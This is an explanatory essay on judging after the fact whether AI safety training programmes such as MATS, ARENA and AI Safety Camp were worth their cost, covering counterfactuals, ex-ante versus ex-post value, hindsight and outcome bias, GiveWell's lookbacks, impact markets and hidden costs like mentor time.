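# Judging after the fact whether an AI safety training programme was worth running

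## AI safety training programmes and what a retrospective assessment asks

AI safety training programmes are courses, bootcamps, project camps and fellowships that prepare people to work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, through technical research or policy. They are part of field-building, which is work meant to increase the number or ability of people in AI safety. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists writing a curriculum, matching newcomers with mentors and managing researchers as typical tasks. A retrospective assessment looks back at a programme once its participants' careers and research are visible, to find out whether the money, staff time and mentor time did more good there than they would have done elsewhere.

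AI safety training programmes have multiplied quickly. According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post announcing a residency by the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation, more than 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. About seven more, for people such as future journalists, founders and policy staff, will take around 300. Neither count includes introductory courses or bootcamps, so the total number of people in training is much higher. Demand for training has grown faster than the number of jobs. In early 2026, Ryan Kidd, co-director of the fellowship programme MATS, estimated on *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the field grows by about 25% a year while applications to MATS grow by 40 to 70%.

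### The main kinds of programme

Introductory courses take the least time. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses of 25 to 40 hours and had more than 10,000 alumni by November 2026. Its *Technical AI Safety* course, for instance, takes either six days at five hours a day or six weeks at five hours a week. Each day or week, students spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call led by an AI safety expert. BlueDot also looks for promising students during the course and introduces them to hiring managers, so it is partly a recruiter. Its home page doesn't list an acceptance rate or a cost per student.

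A technical bootcamp teaches practical skills full-time. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, held its eighth run in London over five weeks in May and June 2026. After an optional week on the basics of neural networks, participants spent a week each on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a model by reward) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do), then finished with a project of their own. Participants mostly do programming exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants in the room. Of 571 applicants, 27 started and 26 finished. *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), a grant notice from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), records £817,200, about $1 million, for ARENA as a whole, so the cost of a single cohort is harder to work out.

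ML4Good (2026) offers a shorter, less specialised bootcamp of eight residential days for about 20 people, on either a technical or a governance track. Tuition, lodging and meals are free. Carolina Oliveira, who has since left the organisation, said in an interview with Gergő Gaspar that each bootcamp draws 130 to 150 applications and that staff interview around 40 people for some 15 minutes each. They accept 20, or roughly one applicant in seven. ML4Good was running twelve bootcamps that year. The publicly reported budget averaged €30,000 per bootcamp and ranged from €22,000 to €40,000. That is about €1,500 a participant on average, most of it pay for teachers and assistants.

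AI Safety Camp is a part-time, online programme. In the edition announced for January to April 2026, participants formed teams around projects that the organisers had already chosen (AI Safety Camp, 2025). Each team has a lead, who proposes the research question and must put in at least ten hours a week. AI Safety Camp's funding case for that edition planned for more than 150 people on up to 40 projects, with optional stipends of $1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member. For the next edition, AI Safety Camp asked donors for up to $126,000 to cover organisers' pay and project expenses, or up to $180,000 with a reserve for later planning. If the next edition also has 150 participants, the smaller sum is $840 per participant, excluding stipends.

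Full-time mentored fellowships are among the most expensive programmes, and MATS is the largest of them. Its fellows work in Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks, each on an independent research project. In its programme description, *Autumn 2026*, MATS promises at least an hour a week with a mentor, usually a researcher at an AI company or a safety organisation. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when they get stuck, and at the end they present their results at a symposium. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of recent applicants received. The main programme is much harder to get into. An unsigned analysis of MATS data gives figures of about 2,200 applicants, 120 offers and 100 mentors for the summer 2026 round.

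For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS (2026) offers $6,400 a month, a computing budget of up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month depending on the track, and housing, meals and travel. When it announced this in August 2026, it had 631 alumni and had moved that year from two cohorts to three. For summer 2027, MATS advertises a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 of computing per fellow. The computing figure is a maximum, and Kidd said on the podcast that most fellows spend far less. The MATS stipend alone is about ten times the estimated cost of a place at AI Safety Camp, including the camp's own stipend. If graduates of the two programmes went on to identical careers for identical reasons, the camp would be far better value.

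### What would have happened otherwise

Much of the difficulty in judging these programmes comes from estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme, not how things stood before it. A doctoral student who enters a fellowship in June and has a research job the following spring might have had the job by then anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every figure for it is an estimate, and some are little more than guesses. ARENA asks its participants to estimate how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone. Their average answer in 2026 was 9.6 weeks, compared with the programme's length of five weeks.

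A training programme can accelerate people, bringing them into the field or to competence sooner than would otherwise have happened, or convert them, bringing in people who would not otherwise have entered at all. A person who converts and then does ten years of research adds up to ten years of work, while a person who arrives six months early adds about half a year. MATS describes its aim as accelerating researchers. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, concludes that conversion matters most for AI Safety Camp because the camp is short and concentrates on newcomers.

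It is often hard to tell whether a programme sped up something a participant would have done anyway or caused something that wouldn't otherwise have happened. One ARENA participant wrote that the programme's main benefit to their learning was that it "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than making it faster. If this participant would never have studied the material alone, an estimate in weeks saved misses most of the effect. Erik Leklem, an AI Safety Camp participant whose US government career already included AI governance, described the camp as a big part of the push into full-time AI safety work. Leklem was clearly moving in that direction before the camp, but we don't know how far along he was.

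Without the programme, its money and its mentors' time would also have gone to other uses. An assessor compares the programme with one specific other use, called the alternative. The value that the resources would have produced there is the opportunity cost. Even a course that is free to its students has an opportunity cost, since its staff could be teaching something else and its donors could be paying for research. A programme was worth running only if it added more value than its opportunity cost.

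Organisers and funders also have to decide before they know how a programme will turn out. The usual tool is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. For example, a fellowship might have one chance in ten of leading to a new research group that does 50 years' worth of useful work, and otherwise change nothing. Its expected value is five years of work. That is more than the value of a course that is certain to add four years, although nine times out of ten the course would have turned out better. A fellowship that produced nothing may therefore have been a sensible choice, so an assessor has to say whether the verdict is based on what people knew when they chose (the ex-ante value) or on what has become known since (the ex-post value).

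### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A retrospective assessment of an AI safety training programme covers four questions: whether the participants did well, whether the programme caused this, whether the result was better than the alternative, and whether the programme should run again. Published reports tend to address the first question and leave readers to infer the rest.

ARENA's 2026 report is a useful example of the difference between participants doing well and doing well because of the programme, partly because it is more open than most. At the end of the five weeks, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety. All six had secured their offers before ARENA began, so the teaching cannot have helped them get those jobs, though it may well make them better at them. ARENA discloses the timing and attributes only two hiring processes, both still under way,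 to the programme. It also calls the overall career results "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool", which fairly describes where the participants stood but gives little indication of how much ARENA contributed.

A hypothetical case shows how much the four answers can differ. A fellowship spends $500,000 and many hours of five senior researchers' time on ten fellows. Two years later, eight of them are doing good safety research, so the participants did well. But six of the eight would have reached similar jobs at about the same time anyway, so the programme added only two researchers. The funder could instead have put the same money and mentors into a bootcamp in a country that had none, which would have added three researchers of equal quality. The fellowship did some good, but the bootcamp would have been a better choice.

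A programme that was the wrong choice the first time may still be worth running again. Suppose the bootcamp has since found another donor and can use no more money, and the next-best use of $500,000 would now add one researcher. If the fellowship can again add two, the funder should pay for it, even though it was wrong to prefer the fellowship the first time. Conversely, a programme that easily beat its alternative when it had few rivals may be poor value in a year when 20 fellowships are recruiting from much the same pool. Past results are evidence for the decision about the next cohort, but costs, applicants and alternatives all change between cohorts.

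### Who is asking, and the order of the work

The right alternative to compare a programme with depends on whose resources it uses. A funder could give the money to another programme or to a research group. An organiser mostly contributes staff time, and wants to know what to change as well as whether to continue. A mentor gives up hours that could go to research or to supervising colleagues. Those hours may be scarcer than the money. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior researchers able to supervise juniors was holding organisations back. A programme could therefore need little of its funder's money but a lot of its mentors' time.

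Applicants spend their own time, and most don't get a place. The first stage of applying to MATS takes a few hours. Those who go furthest on the empirical research track also take a coding assessment of three to five hours, then any interviews and work tests the mentors set. A successful applicant gives up 10 to 12 weeks of other work or study. Applicants also have reason to count results differently from funders. If a fellowship helps someone win a job that an equally able candidate would otherwise have taken, that person is better off but the field gains almost nothing. A funder who ignores this effect, called displacement, will overrate programmes whose graduates compete for a fixed number of posts.

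The assessor first establishes whose decision is under review and when they made it. The next step is to count the resources used, including mentors' and participants' time that never appears in a budget, and to name the alternative. This is best done before looking at how the cohort turned out, because anyone who already knows the results can choose a weak alternative to favour a programme they like. The assessor then estimates what participants would have done anyway, starting with alumni surveys and career records and, where possible, improving the estimate by comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The estimate also has to be corrected for displacement, for participants who would have entered the field later anyway, and for credit shared with other programmes, since one researcher may pass through BlueDot, ARENA and MATS in turn. Someone must then judge how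 good the people and their research have proved to be, because the value of a year's work depends on its quality and the importance of the problem. The assessor needs all of this to calculate whether the programme beat its alternative, and with what margin of error.

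## Judging the programme and judging the decision to run it

The ex-ante and ex-post verdicts need separate calculations, one for the decision to run the programme and one for the programme itself.

Both calculations compare the same two quantities. V(P) is the value of everything that follows if the programme runs, and V(A) is the value of everything that follows if the same money and time go to the alternative. Whatever the participants would have achieved in either case appears in both and cancels out. The ex-ante value, which judges the decision, is

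E[V(P) − V(A) | what was known then]

and the ex-post value, which judges the programme, is

E[V(P) − V(A) | what is known now]

E stands for expected value, and the vertical bar means "given".

The earlier example compared a fellowship that had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a research group worth 50 years of work with a course certain to add four years. The fellowship's ex-ante value relative to the course is 5 − 4 = 1 year. If the group forms and looks sure to deliver its 50 years, the ex-post value is 46. If no group forms, it is −4. Weighted by their probabilities, these results average 1, which matches the ex-ante value, as it will whenever the original probabilities were right. One fellowship that leads to no group is therefore weak evidence of a bad forecast, but a long run of them is strong evidence. If a funder backed 40 such fellowships and none led to a group, either the funder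 was very unlucky (the chance is about 1.5%) or the one-in-ten estimate was too high.

"What was known then" should include what the funder could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise, funders could excuse any mistake by not asking questions. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends grants, mostly in global health, makes a similar distinction. In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Adam Salisbury gave two examples of delays. Staff could hardly have predicted Covid-19, which disrupted a grant for pneumonia treatment in Tanzania, but they should have foreseen that a presidential election would hold up a malaria vaccine rollout in Kenya. Similarly, a fellowship's funder can't predict that a mentor will fall ill, but can ask whether the mentors have time to supervise.

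Without the E and the bar, the formula gives the realised difference, V(P) − V(A), which is how much better things turned out because the programme ran. Nobody can observe this difference, because the alternative did not happen. Even V(P) is uncertain, because the final value of safety research depends on future events. A method that an alumnus invents for detecting deception in AI models may prevent a disaster in ten years, or developers may never use it. Two careful assessments, made now and in 2030, can therefore give different ex-post values without either containing a mistake.

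### Two rules for a fair comparison

Assessors should apply new knowledge to the alternative as well as to the programme. Suppose a funder expected a fellowship to produce 10 units of value, 6 of them from research on a particular method, and expected grants to established researchers working on the same method to produce 8. The method then turns out not to work. An assessor who corrects only the fellowship's figure compares 4 with 8 and concludes that the fellowship was a mistake. But the grants would have paid for research on the same failed method, so they might have produced nothing. If the established researchers had an even chance of noticing the problem early and switching to work worth 4 units, the expected value of the grants was 2, and the fellowship was still better.

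This rule is easy to break because a programme's failures show up in its publications and its alumni's careers, while nobody records the failures the alternative would have had. The rule also applies to good news. If new donors arrived and the number of safety jobs doubled, a fellowship's alumni will look successful, but people trained or funded under the alternative would also have found jobs more easily.

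The alternative must also be the one the funder would have chosen at the time, because the best option picked in hindsight beats almost anything. Suppose 20 projects looked equally good, each with a 5% chance of being worth 100 and otherwise worth 2. Each has an expected value of 6.9. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is worth 100, so the best of the 20 has an expected value of about 65. An assessor who compares the funder's choice with the project that turned out best will conclude that most funders chose badly, even though no funder could have chosen better at the time.

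A funder who considered only poor options can still be criticised under the ex-ante standard if they could easily have found a better one. The assessor has to show that this option looked better at the time. Listing the candidate options is a separate task. Once the assessor has chosen one, they use the same option in the ex-post calculation and change only the estimate of its value.

### Right to start and right to stop

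A few exceptional people may account for a large part of a fellowship's value, which makes its record hard to interpret. Suppose a cohort is worth 100 if it produces a major founder (someone who goes on to start an important research organisation) and 2 otherwise. The chance of a founder is either 5% or 1% per cohort, and at first these seem equally likely. The alternative to running a cohort is worth 4.7.

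At the start, the chance of a founder averages 3%, so the expected value of a cohort is 0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 2 = 4.94. This is more than 4.7, so the funder is right to start.

Ten cohorts then pass without a founder. This has a probability of about 60% if the true chance is 5% (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times), and about 90% if it is 1%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, lowers the probability that the true chance is 5% from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.90), or about 40%. The next cohort now has about a 2.6% chance of producing a founder. Its expected value is 4.54, which is less than 4.7, so the funder should switch to the alternative.

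None of this makes the decision to start a mistake. Even at the beginning, there was a 75% chance that ten cohorts would produce no founder. But the programme has done badly so far, because its ten cohorts were worth 20 in total and the alternative would have been worth 47. An assessor should publish both the shortfall of 27 and the original advantage of 0.24 per cohort, since readers who see only the shortfall may blame the funder for a sensible bet, and a funder who sees only the advantage may keep paying.

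The case for stopping compares one more cohort with one more round of the alternative, but leaves out what the funder would learn from that cohort. If the eleventh cohort produced a founder, the estimated value of each later cohort would rise to 5.99, which is 1.29 above the alternative. The chance of a founder is 2.6%, so this possibility adds about 0.03 in expected value for each later cohort the funder could run. The eleventh cohort itself is expected to produce 0.16 less value than the alternative, so a funder with at least five more rounds to allocate after it should run it, and a funder with fewer should stop.

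The example also assumes that the fellowship's record is not evidence about the alternative. If the alternative were another fellowship that recruits similar people in the hope of producing the same kind of founder, ten cohorts without such a founder should lower the estimate for the alternative too, and there might no longer be a reason to switch.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

An ex-ante judgement requires the assessor to set aside how things turned out, and people are bad at this. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a manager who hires someone with solid credentials. The new employee disappoints, and senior management then finds "warning signs" that the manager supposedly missed. Anyone who rereads a fellowship's admission files after some fellows have dropped out is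 in the same position as senior management.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that led to research on the bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group saw only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of these four groups received false information.

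Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, with four events and several classes of students, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability, and the mean increase was 10.8 percentage points. In one class, students who knew no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Measured in odds, the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand. This matters for judging fellowships because a fellow who founds a major organisation is an unlikely outcome that looks obvious afterwards.

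In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, students who knew an outcome had to guess the answers of other students who didn't, and the gap was 8.7 points. The third is the closest to an assessor's task, since an assessor also has to work out how a decision looked to someone else.

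Later studies confirm that the bias exists, but their estimates of its size vary. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39, meaning that the groups differed by 0.39 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, which converts to a d of about 0.35, roughly the same as the 2004 result.

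Direct repeats of Fischhoff's second experiment have had less consistent results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues found the effect in 2021, with 890 participants and a d of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a d of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure, from 2024, may come from the same data, since its summary describes the result in nearly the same words. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment on how people judge scientific findings, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives a d of 0.40 for it. An assessor should expect some bias but can't remove it by subtracting ten points from every estimate.

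Outcome bias, a separate problem, is rating a decision by its result even when the probabilities are known and there is nothing to misremember. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a man of 55 with chest pain could have a heart operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead. The students rated the quality of thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions.

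Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The same students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The effects were much larger (d = 0.77 to 1.1). Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, d was 0.64. This is better evidence than the original experiment, and it suggests that sincerely believing outcomes should not count does little to stop an assessor from being influenced by them.

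In other experiments, which used monetary gambles, Baron and Hershey found that people also rated a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. A funder who turned down a rival bootcamp could therefore look wise just because the bootcamp later collapsed.

Outcomes have legitimate uses. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision if the assessor doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that results can improve the probabilities used in similar decisions later. The funder in the founder example uses results in this second way when it stops after ten cohorts. Roese and Vohs similarly argue that hindsight is useful for present and future choices, but becomes an error when people use it to judge someone who couldn't have had it.

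### Remedies and the evidence for them

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. The simplest way to help assessors do this is to give them a forecast that the funder wrote before the programme began. It could include the number of people the funder expected the programme to bring into the field, the chance of an exceptional success, and the alternative the funder turned down.

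Forecasts are worth writing down because people misremember them. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. Fischhoff reports that people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. Roese and Vohs add that hindsight bias grows with time. They suggest that the best time to judge an event in retrospect may be a few hours afterwards, which is too soon for research careers that take years to develop. A written forecast doesn't depend on memory, but a later reader may still find it foolish for reasons that only became clear afterwards.

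Hiding the outcome from the assessor also deals with that problem. The experiments support this fairly directly, because telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped in Fischhoff's study, and believing it was irrelevant didn't remove its effect in Aiyer's. An outside reader could receive the original proposal, the budget and a description of the alternative, with names removed, and judge the decision before learning what happened. Somebody else would then assess the results. But many readers would still recognise the programme in a field as small as AI safety, and people's ratings of researchers are noisy even when nobody knows the outcome. The experiments also used students and online volunteers rather than grant-makers, so it is unclear how much a funder would gain.

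Assessors should also list past failures alongside successes. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. If a funder investigates only its failed fellowships, it will find carelessness only there, even if it was just as careless about the ones that succeeded. Listing every programme from the same funding round, including those that closed, shows how often similar-looking proposals worked. This advice is based on reasoning about sampling, not on a trial of the method.

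In an experiment on a related technique, researchers gave physicians a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, then told them which was correct. Some of the physicians also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. According to Roese and Vohs, this reduced hindsight bias without eliminating it. They call the approach consistently effective but recommend asking for no more than two or three alternative explanations, because people who struggle to think of more may decide that the actual outcome was inevitable. However, among the 95 studies Guilbault and colleagues examined, those that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects, though pooling different techniques may have hidden one that works. Asking an assessor for two ways in which a successful fellowship could have failed still takes little time and is worth adding to written forecasts.

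It is unclear whether experience protects people from hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Roese and Vohs think that expertise helps where feedback is clear and frequent, as in chess or weather forecasting. Funders of training programmes get feedback that is neither clear nor frequent, because there are only a few cohorts a year and people still dispute the results several years later.

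Organisers who assess their own programmes also have their self-esteem to protect. Roese and Vohs review several studies in which people who felt in control of a situation tended to describe a failure as unforeseeable. An organiser may therefore remember a good cohort as the result of careful selection and a bad one as bad luck.

### GiveWell's lookbacks

GiveWell, for example, checks the results of its past grants against recorded forecasts, in reviews it calls lookbacks. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) explains that GiveWell usually does these reviews two to three years after a grant, to assess how well the grant met the original expectations. The stated aims are accountability and learning.

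One of the first lookbacks covered New Incentives, which offers small cash payments in northern Nigeria to encourage caregivers to have their children vaccinated. GiveWell based the main comparison on its initial grant of $17 million, for 2021 to 2023. It had predicted that the grant would prevent about 4,000 deaths and now estimates about 8,000. In the GiveWell webinar, Alex Cohen attributed the difference mainly to cost, which was about half the expected $40 per child. The programme had grown from about 70,000 children a year in 2020 to 1.5 million in 2023, which spread its fixed costs over more children. New Incentives had also found savings, and the Nigerian currency had lost value, so each dollar bought more.

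Cohen recalled that the grant had been close to GiveWell's funding threshold and said that, looking back, it would have been a mistake not to make it. That is reasonable in hindsight, but declining would not necessarily have been a bad decision at the time, since staff could not have counted on the currency falling. And if the alternative had been another Nigerian programme that paid its workers in local currency, the devaluation would have made that cheaper too.

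This is also the main limitation of lookbacks as a model for judging training programmes. By comparing results with a forecast, a funder can learn whether the forecast was accurate, but not whether the grant did better than the alternative would have. A fellowship could do twice as well as expected and still do worse than the alternative would have done that year.

GiveWell has also published results that were worse than expected. It had funded chlorine dispensers beside water points, run by the charity Evidence Action, expecting about half of people to use them, but only about a sixth did. Evidence Action's routine monitoring had given much higher numbers, and GiveWell only became suspicious when a separate study in some of the same areas of Kenya found low use. An independent team then repeated the monitoring. Julie Faller of GiveWell said that most of the gap probably came from staff departing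 from the written procedure, for example in choosing which households to visit. Training programmes mostly rely on surveys of their own alumni, so they also need an outside check.

Sometimes it is hard to tell what would have happened without the programme. GiveWell funded the nonprofit Results for Development to help Tanzania's government supply health facilities with amoxicillin, a treatment for pneumonia. Availability rose from about 50% in 2017 to 90% in 2022, but the government already wanted to raise it and might have managed alone. GiveWell therefore tracked several medicines that the grant didn't cover. Their availability rose more slowly, which Salisbury took as some evidence that the grant made a difference. The comparison is imperfect because the government may have cared more about amoxicillin than about the other medicines. A fellowship could similarly compare its alumni's careers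 with those of people it did not train.

Faller advised matching the timing of the lookback to the period in which the grant should produce its benefits. The lookback for a programming bootcamp could come within months, while a fellowship meant to produce research leaders needs years. An early review of the fellowship can still catch problems with costs or recruitment. Funders also need to arrange data collection at the start, because much of the data is hard to recover afterwards.

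Lookbacks can contain errors. GiveWell published the New Incentives review on July 9, 2025 and found a mistake in its impact estimates on July 21. It rechecked that review and one of the charity Helen Keller, and published corrections. GiveWell also kept the original, *Lookback* (2025), online with a notice that it expected the main conclusion to hold. Readers can see what changed, which is rarely possible with training programmes' impact reports.

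### Paying for good results afterwards

If results are easier to judge than proposals, funders could pay for programmes that have already succeeded. *Impact Markets*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one way to organise this. In an impact market, a charity's founder sells shares in a planned project to investors, who hope to make a profit. If the project succeeds, a foundation or other donor buys the impact from them. The investors bear the risk of failure, and the donor doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed.

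Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) object in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that investors share in a project's benefits but not in its harms. A share in a disastrous project is worth nothing, the same as a share in one that made no difference. Suppose a training programme has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of doing 20 units of harm, perhaps by preparing people who go on to speed up dangerous AI development. Its expected value is 10 − 18 = −8. But the shares have an expected value of up to 10, so investors would pay for a programme they expect to do more harm than good. The danger is greatest in fields such as AI safety, where projects can do lasting damage by accident.

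Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that the problem would be solved by asking donors to pay no more than the programme's ex-ante value, which here would mean paying nothing. Some donors will follow a simpler rule, such as buying whatever impact they like, and the price depends on the most generous future buyer rather than the most careful. Hindsight bias will also tend to make even a careful buyer overestimate how promising a successful gamble looked at the start. Investors can anticipate this and fund the gamble.

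Commenters on the post proposed ways to make investors bear the losses. A project's backers could put up money that they would forfeit if the project did harm, but someone would have to estimate the possible harm of every project in advance to set the amount. Backers could instead buy insurance against the full cost of any harm and leave that estimate to the insurer. But they would have to buy it before starting, when few of them expect to sell their impact. Both schemes need someone to recognise the harm later and assign responsibility for it, which is difficult if the harm is a slight acceleration of AI development.

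Denis Drescher and the rest of the team then building an impact market accepted that the risks were real but thought the benefits were larger. If one project in ten succeeds, a donor who pays only for successes has a tenth as many projects to evaluate, and investors may know of good projects that donors would never hear about. The team pointed out that prizes already reward results and don't routinely cause catastrophes. It also promised to remove risky projects and to concentrate on work such as papers and articles, which has a clear author and a finished product. A training programme fits that standard poorly because most of its impact comes through what other people go on to do.

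Another commenter compared impact markets with ordinary start-ups, whose investors can also lose no more than they put in. Society accepts this because it encourages new ventures. One reply was that a harmful company can usually be sued or stopped before it grows, whereas some projects have lasting effects even if nobody continues them. Ofer added that the projects most likely to depend on an impact market are those no conventional funder would support, which makes them more likely than average to be harmful. The comparison with start-ups is therefore most convincing for small, repeatable projects whose effects appear quickly. It might hold for an introductory course, but it would not hold for a fellowship that places people at frontier AI companies.

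A funder can create the same incentive without any market. If it renews fellowships that have famous alumni and drops the rest, an organiser gains by taking risks and loses no more from a harmful cohort than from a useless one. To avoid this, the funder has to count harm as negative rather than zero, and base renewal partly on how good the organiser's earlier choices looked when they were made.

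## The resources used and their best alternative use

An assessor needs a figure for V(A), the value of the alternative, in both the ex-ante and the ex-post calculation. Estimating it requires knowing what the programme used, much of which never appears in the organisers' accounts.

### The cost list

Cash spending is the easiest part to count, because the organisers should have records of what they paid for stipends, housing, meals, travel, computing and teachers. Some costs fall on other people, though. A bootcamp that meets in its organiser's own office may record no rent, even if someone else wanted the desks. Assessments also cost money. AI Safety Camp's organisers paid Arb Research $10,000 for theirs from separate funding, when they were proposing to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on the camp.

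Organisers spend time recruiting, choosing participants, writing teaching material and dealing with whatever goes wrong. In *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, Vili and Dmitrii say they ran a six-week course without agreeing in advance who was responsible for what, and lost a lot of time to improvised meetings about trivial problems. A budget written before the course would have missed those hours, so an assessor should ask organisers how long they actually worked. Some of the first cohort's hours go into a curriculum that later cohorts reuse. Those hours count in full when judging the whole programme, but a funder deciding on the next cohort can ignore them, because ending the programme won't recover them.

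Mentors often cost a programme little because a company or university already pays their salaries. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS reported that mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss research with fellows. Over ten weeks that comes to 10 to 20 hours, plus the time they spend choosing fellows and reading drafts.

Unpaid time can be a large part of the total. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy estimated that a mentoring programme for young people cost $2,322 per participant a year, including the volunteers' time. Its second estimate, which excluded that time, was $1,491, so leaving it out understates the cost by more than a third. The proportion will differ for an AI safety fellowship, which pays its participants and uses mentors whose time is worth more.

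Participants give up other work to take part. MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer. Alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) without a mentor came to 24%, and a job at a technology company outside alignment came to 21%. Giving up alignment research is a loss to AI safety, while giving up a technology job mostly affects the fellow and the employer. If an assessor has already subtracted the research that fellows would have done anyway from the programme's benefits, also treating it as a cost would count it twice.

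Applying takes each person little time, but the total is large. MATS told summer 2026 applicants to expect the general application to take one to two hours. At that rate, the roughly 2,200 applicants spent 2,200 to 4,400 hours on it, or one to two years of full-time work, not counting tests or interviews. That is 18 to 37 hours for each of the 120 offers, which is more time than many fellows spend talking with their mentors.

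Rejection may also discourage people. Gavin Leech, an AI Safety Camp alumnus who co-founded Arb, wrote in the discussion of Arb's assessment that the camp's main benefit had been encouragement. Leech argued that rejection mostly hurts people who are unsure of themselves and feel they need that kind of permission. Leech recalled that the camp accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018 and MATS about 3% in 2023, although Ryan Kidd of MATS put the MATS rate at about 15% in the same discussion.

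Even a small effect of rejection on applicants' confidence could matter. If one in 200 of the roughly 2,080 people MATS turned away in summer 2026 gave up a safety career they would otherwise have had, the field would lose about ten researchers. An assessor would have to weigh that loss against whatever the 120 fellows gained. Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp assumes that the camp doesn't harm its participants or the field, so its figures include no such loss.

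### When pay understates the value of time

The simplest way to price an hour of someone's work is by their salary. This is reasonable if the organisation could hire an equally good replacement for the same money, but AI safety organisations often can't. Salaries also vary too much between employers to be a good guide to value. In 2023, critics of Redwood Research, a technical AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated that its junior and mid-level research engineers earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year. They put a local academic researcher's pay at $40,000 to $50,000 and a comparable company researcher's at $200,000 to $500,000.

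A better price for staff time than salary is the amount an organisation would give up to keep the person. Suppose a researcher earns $200,000 a year, and the employer would turn down a donation of $600,000 if accepting it meant losing the researcher for that year. Two months spent running a bootcamp then cost about $100,000, compared with $33,000 in salary. The figures differ because people who care about AI safety often accept less than their work is worth, and a nonprofit has no sales figures from which to estimate the difference.

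The gap may be wider for mentors. If a programme has money for more fellows but nobody to supervise them, the value of an hour of a mentor's time is whatever another fellow would have gained from it. Economists call this a shadow price, the value of one more unit of something scarce, regardless of what anyone pays for it. Mentors' time can therefore be the most valuable resource a programme uses, even when they are unpaid.

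Pricing staff time too low also favours programmes in which staff time is a larger share of the cost. The Center for AI Safety (2023), a research and field-building nonprofit, included staff time when it modelled the costs and benefits of its own events. A social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, cost $5,200, of which $2,700 was fixed costs, a category that includes time spent on design. A workshop at the same conference cost $110,000, of which $6,200 was fixed costs. If all the fixed costs are staff time, and that time is worth five times its price, the cost of the social triples to $16,000, while the workshop's rises by less than a quarter.

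### Counting stipends once

A stipend pays for a participant's time, so an assessor who adds it to the salary the participant gave up counts that time twice. If a fellow leaves a job paying $10,000 a month for the $6,400 that MATS pays, the total cost is $10,000 a month, of which the funder bears $6,400 and the fellow $3,600. Adding the whole salary to the stipend would give $16,400.

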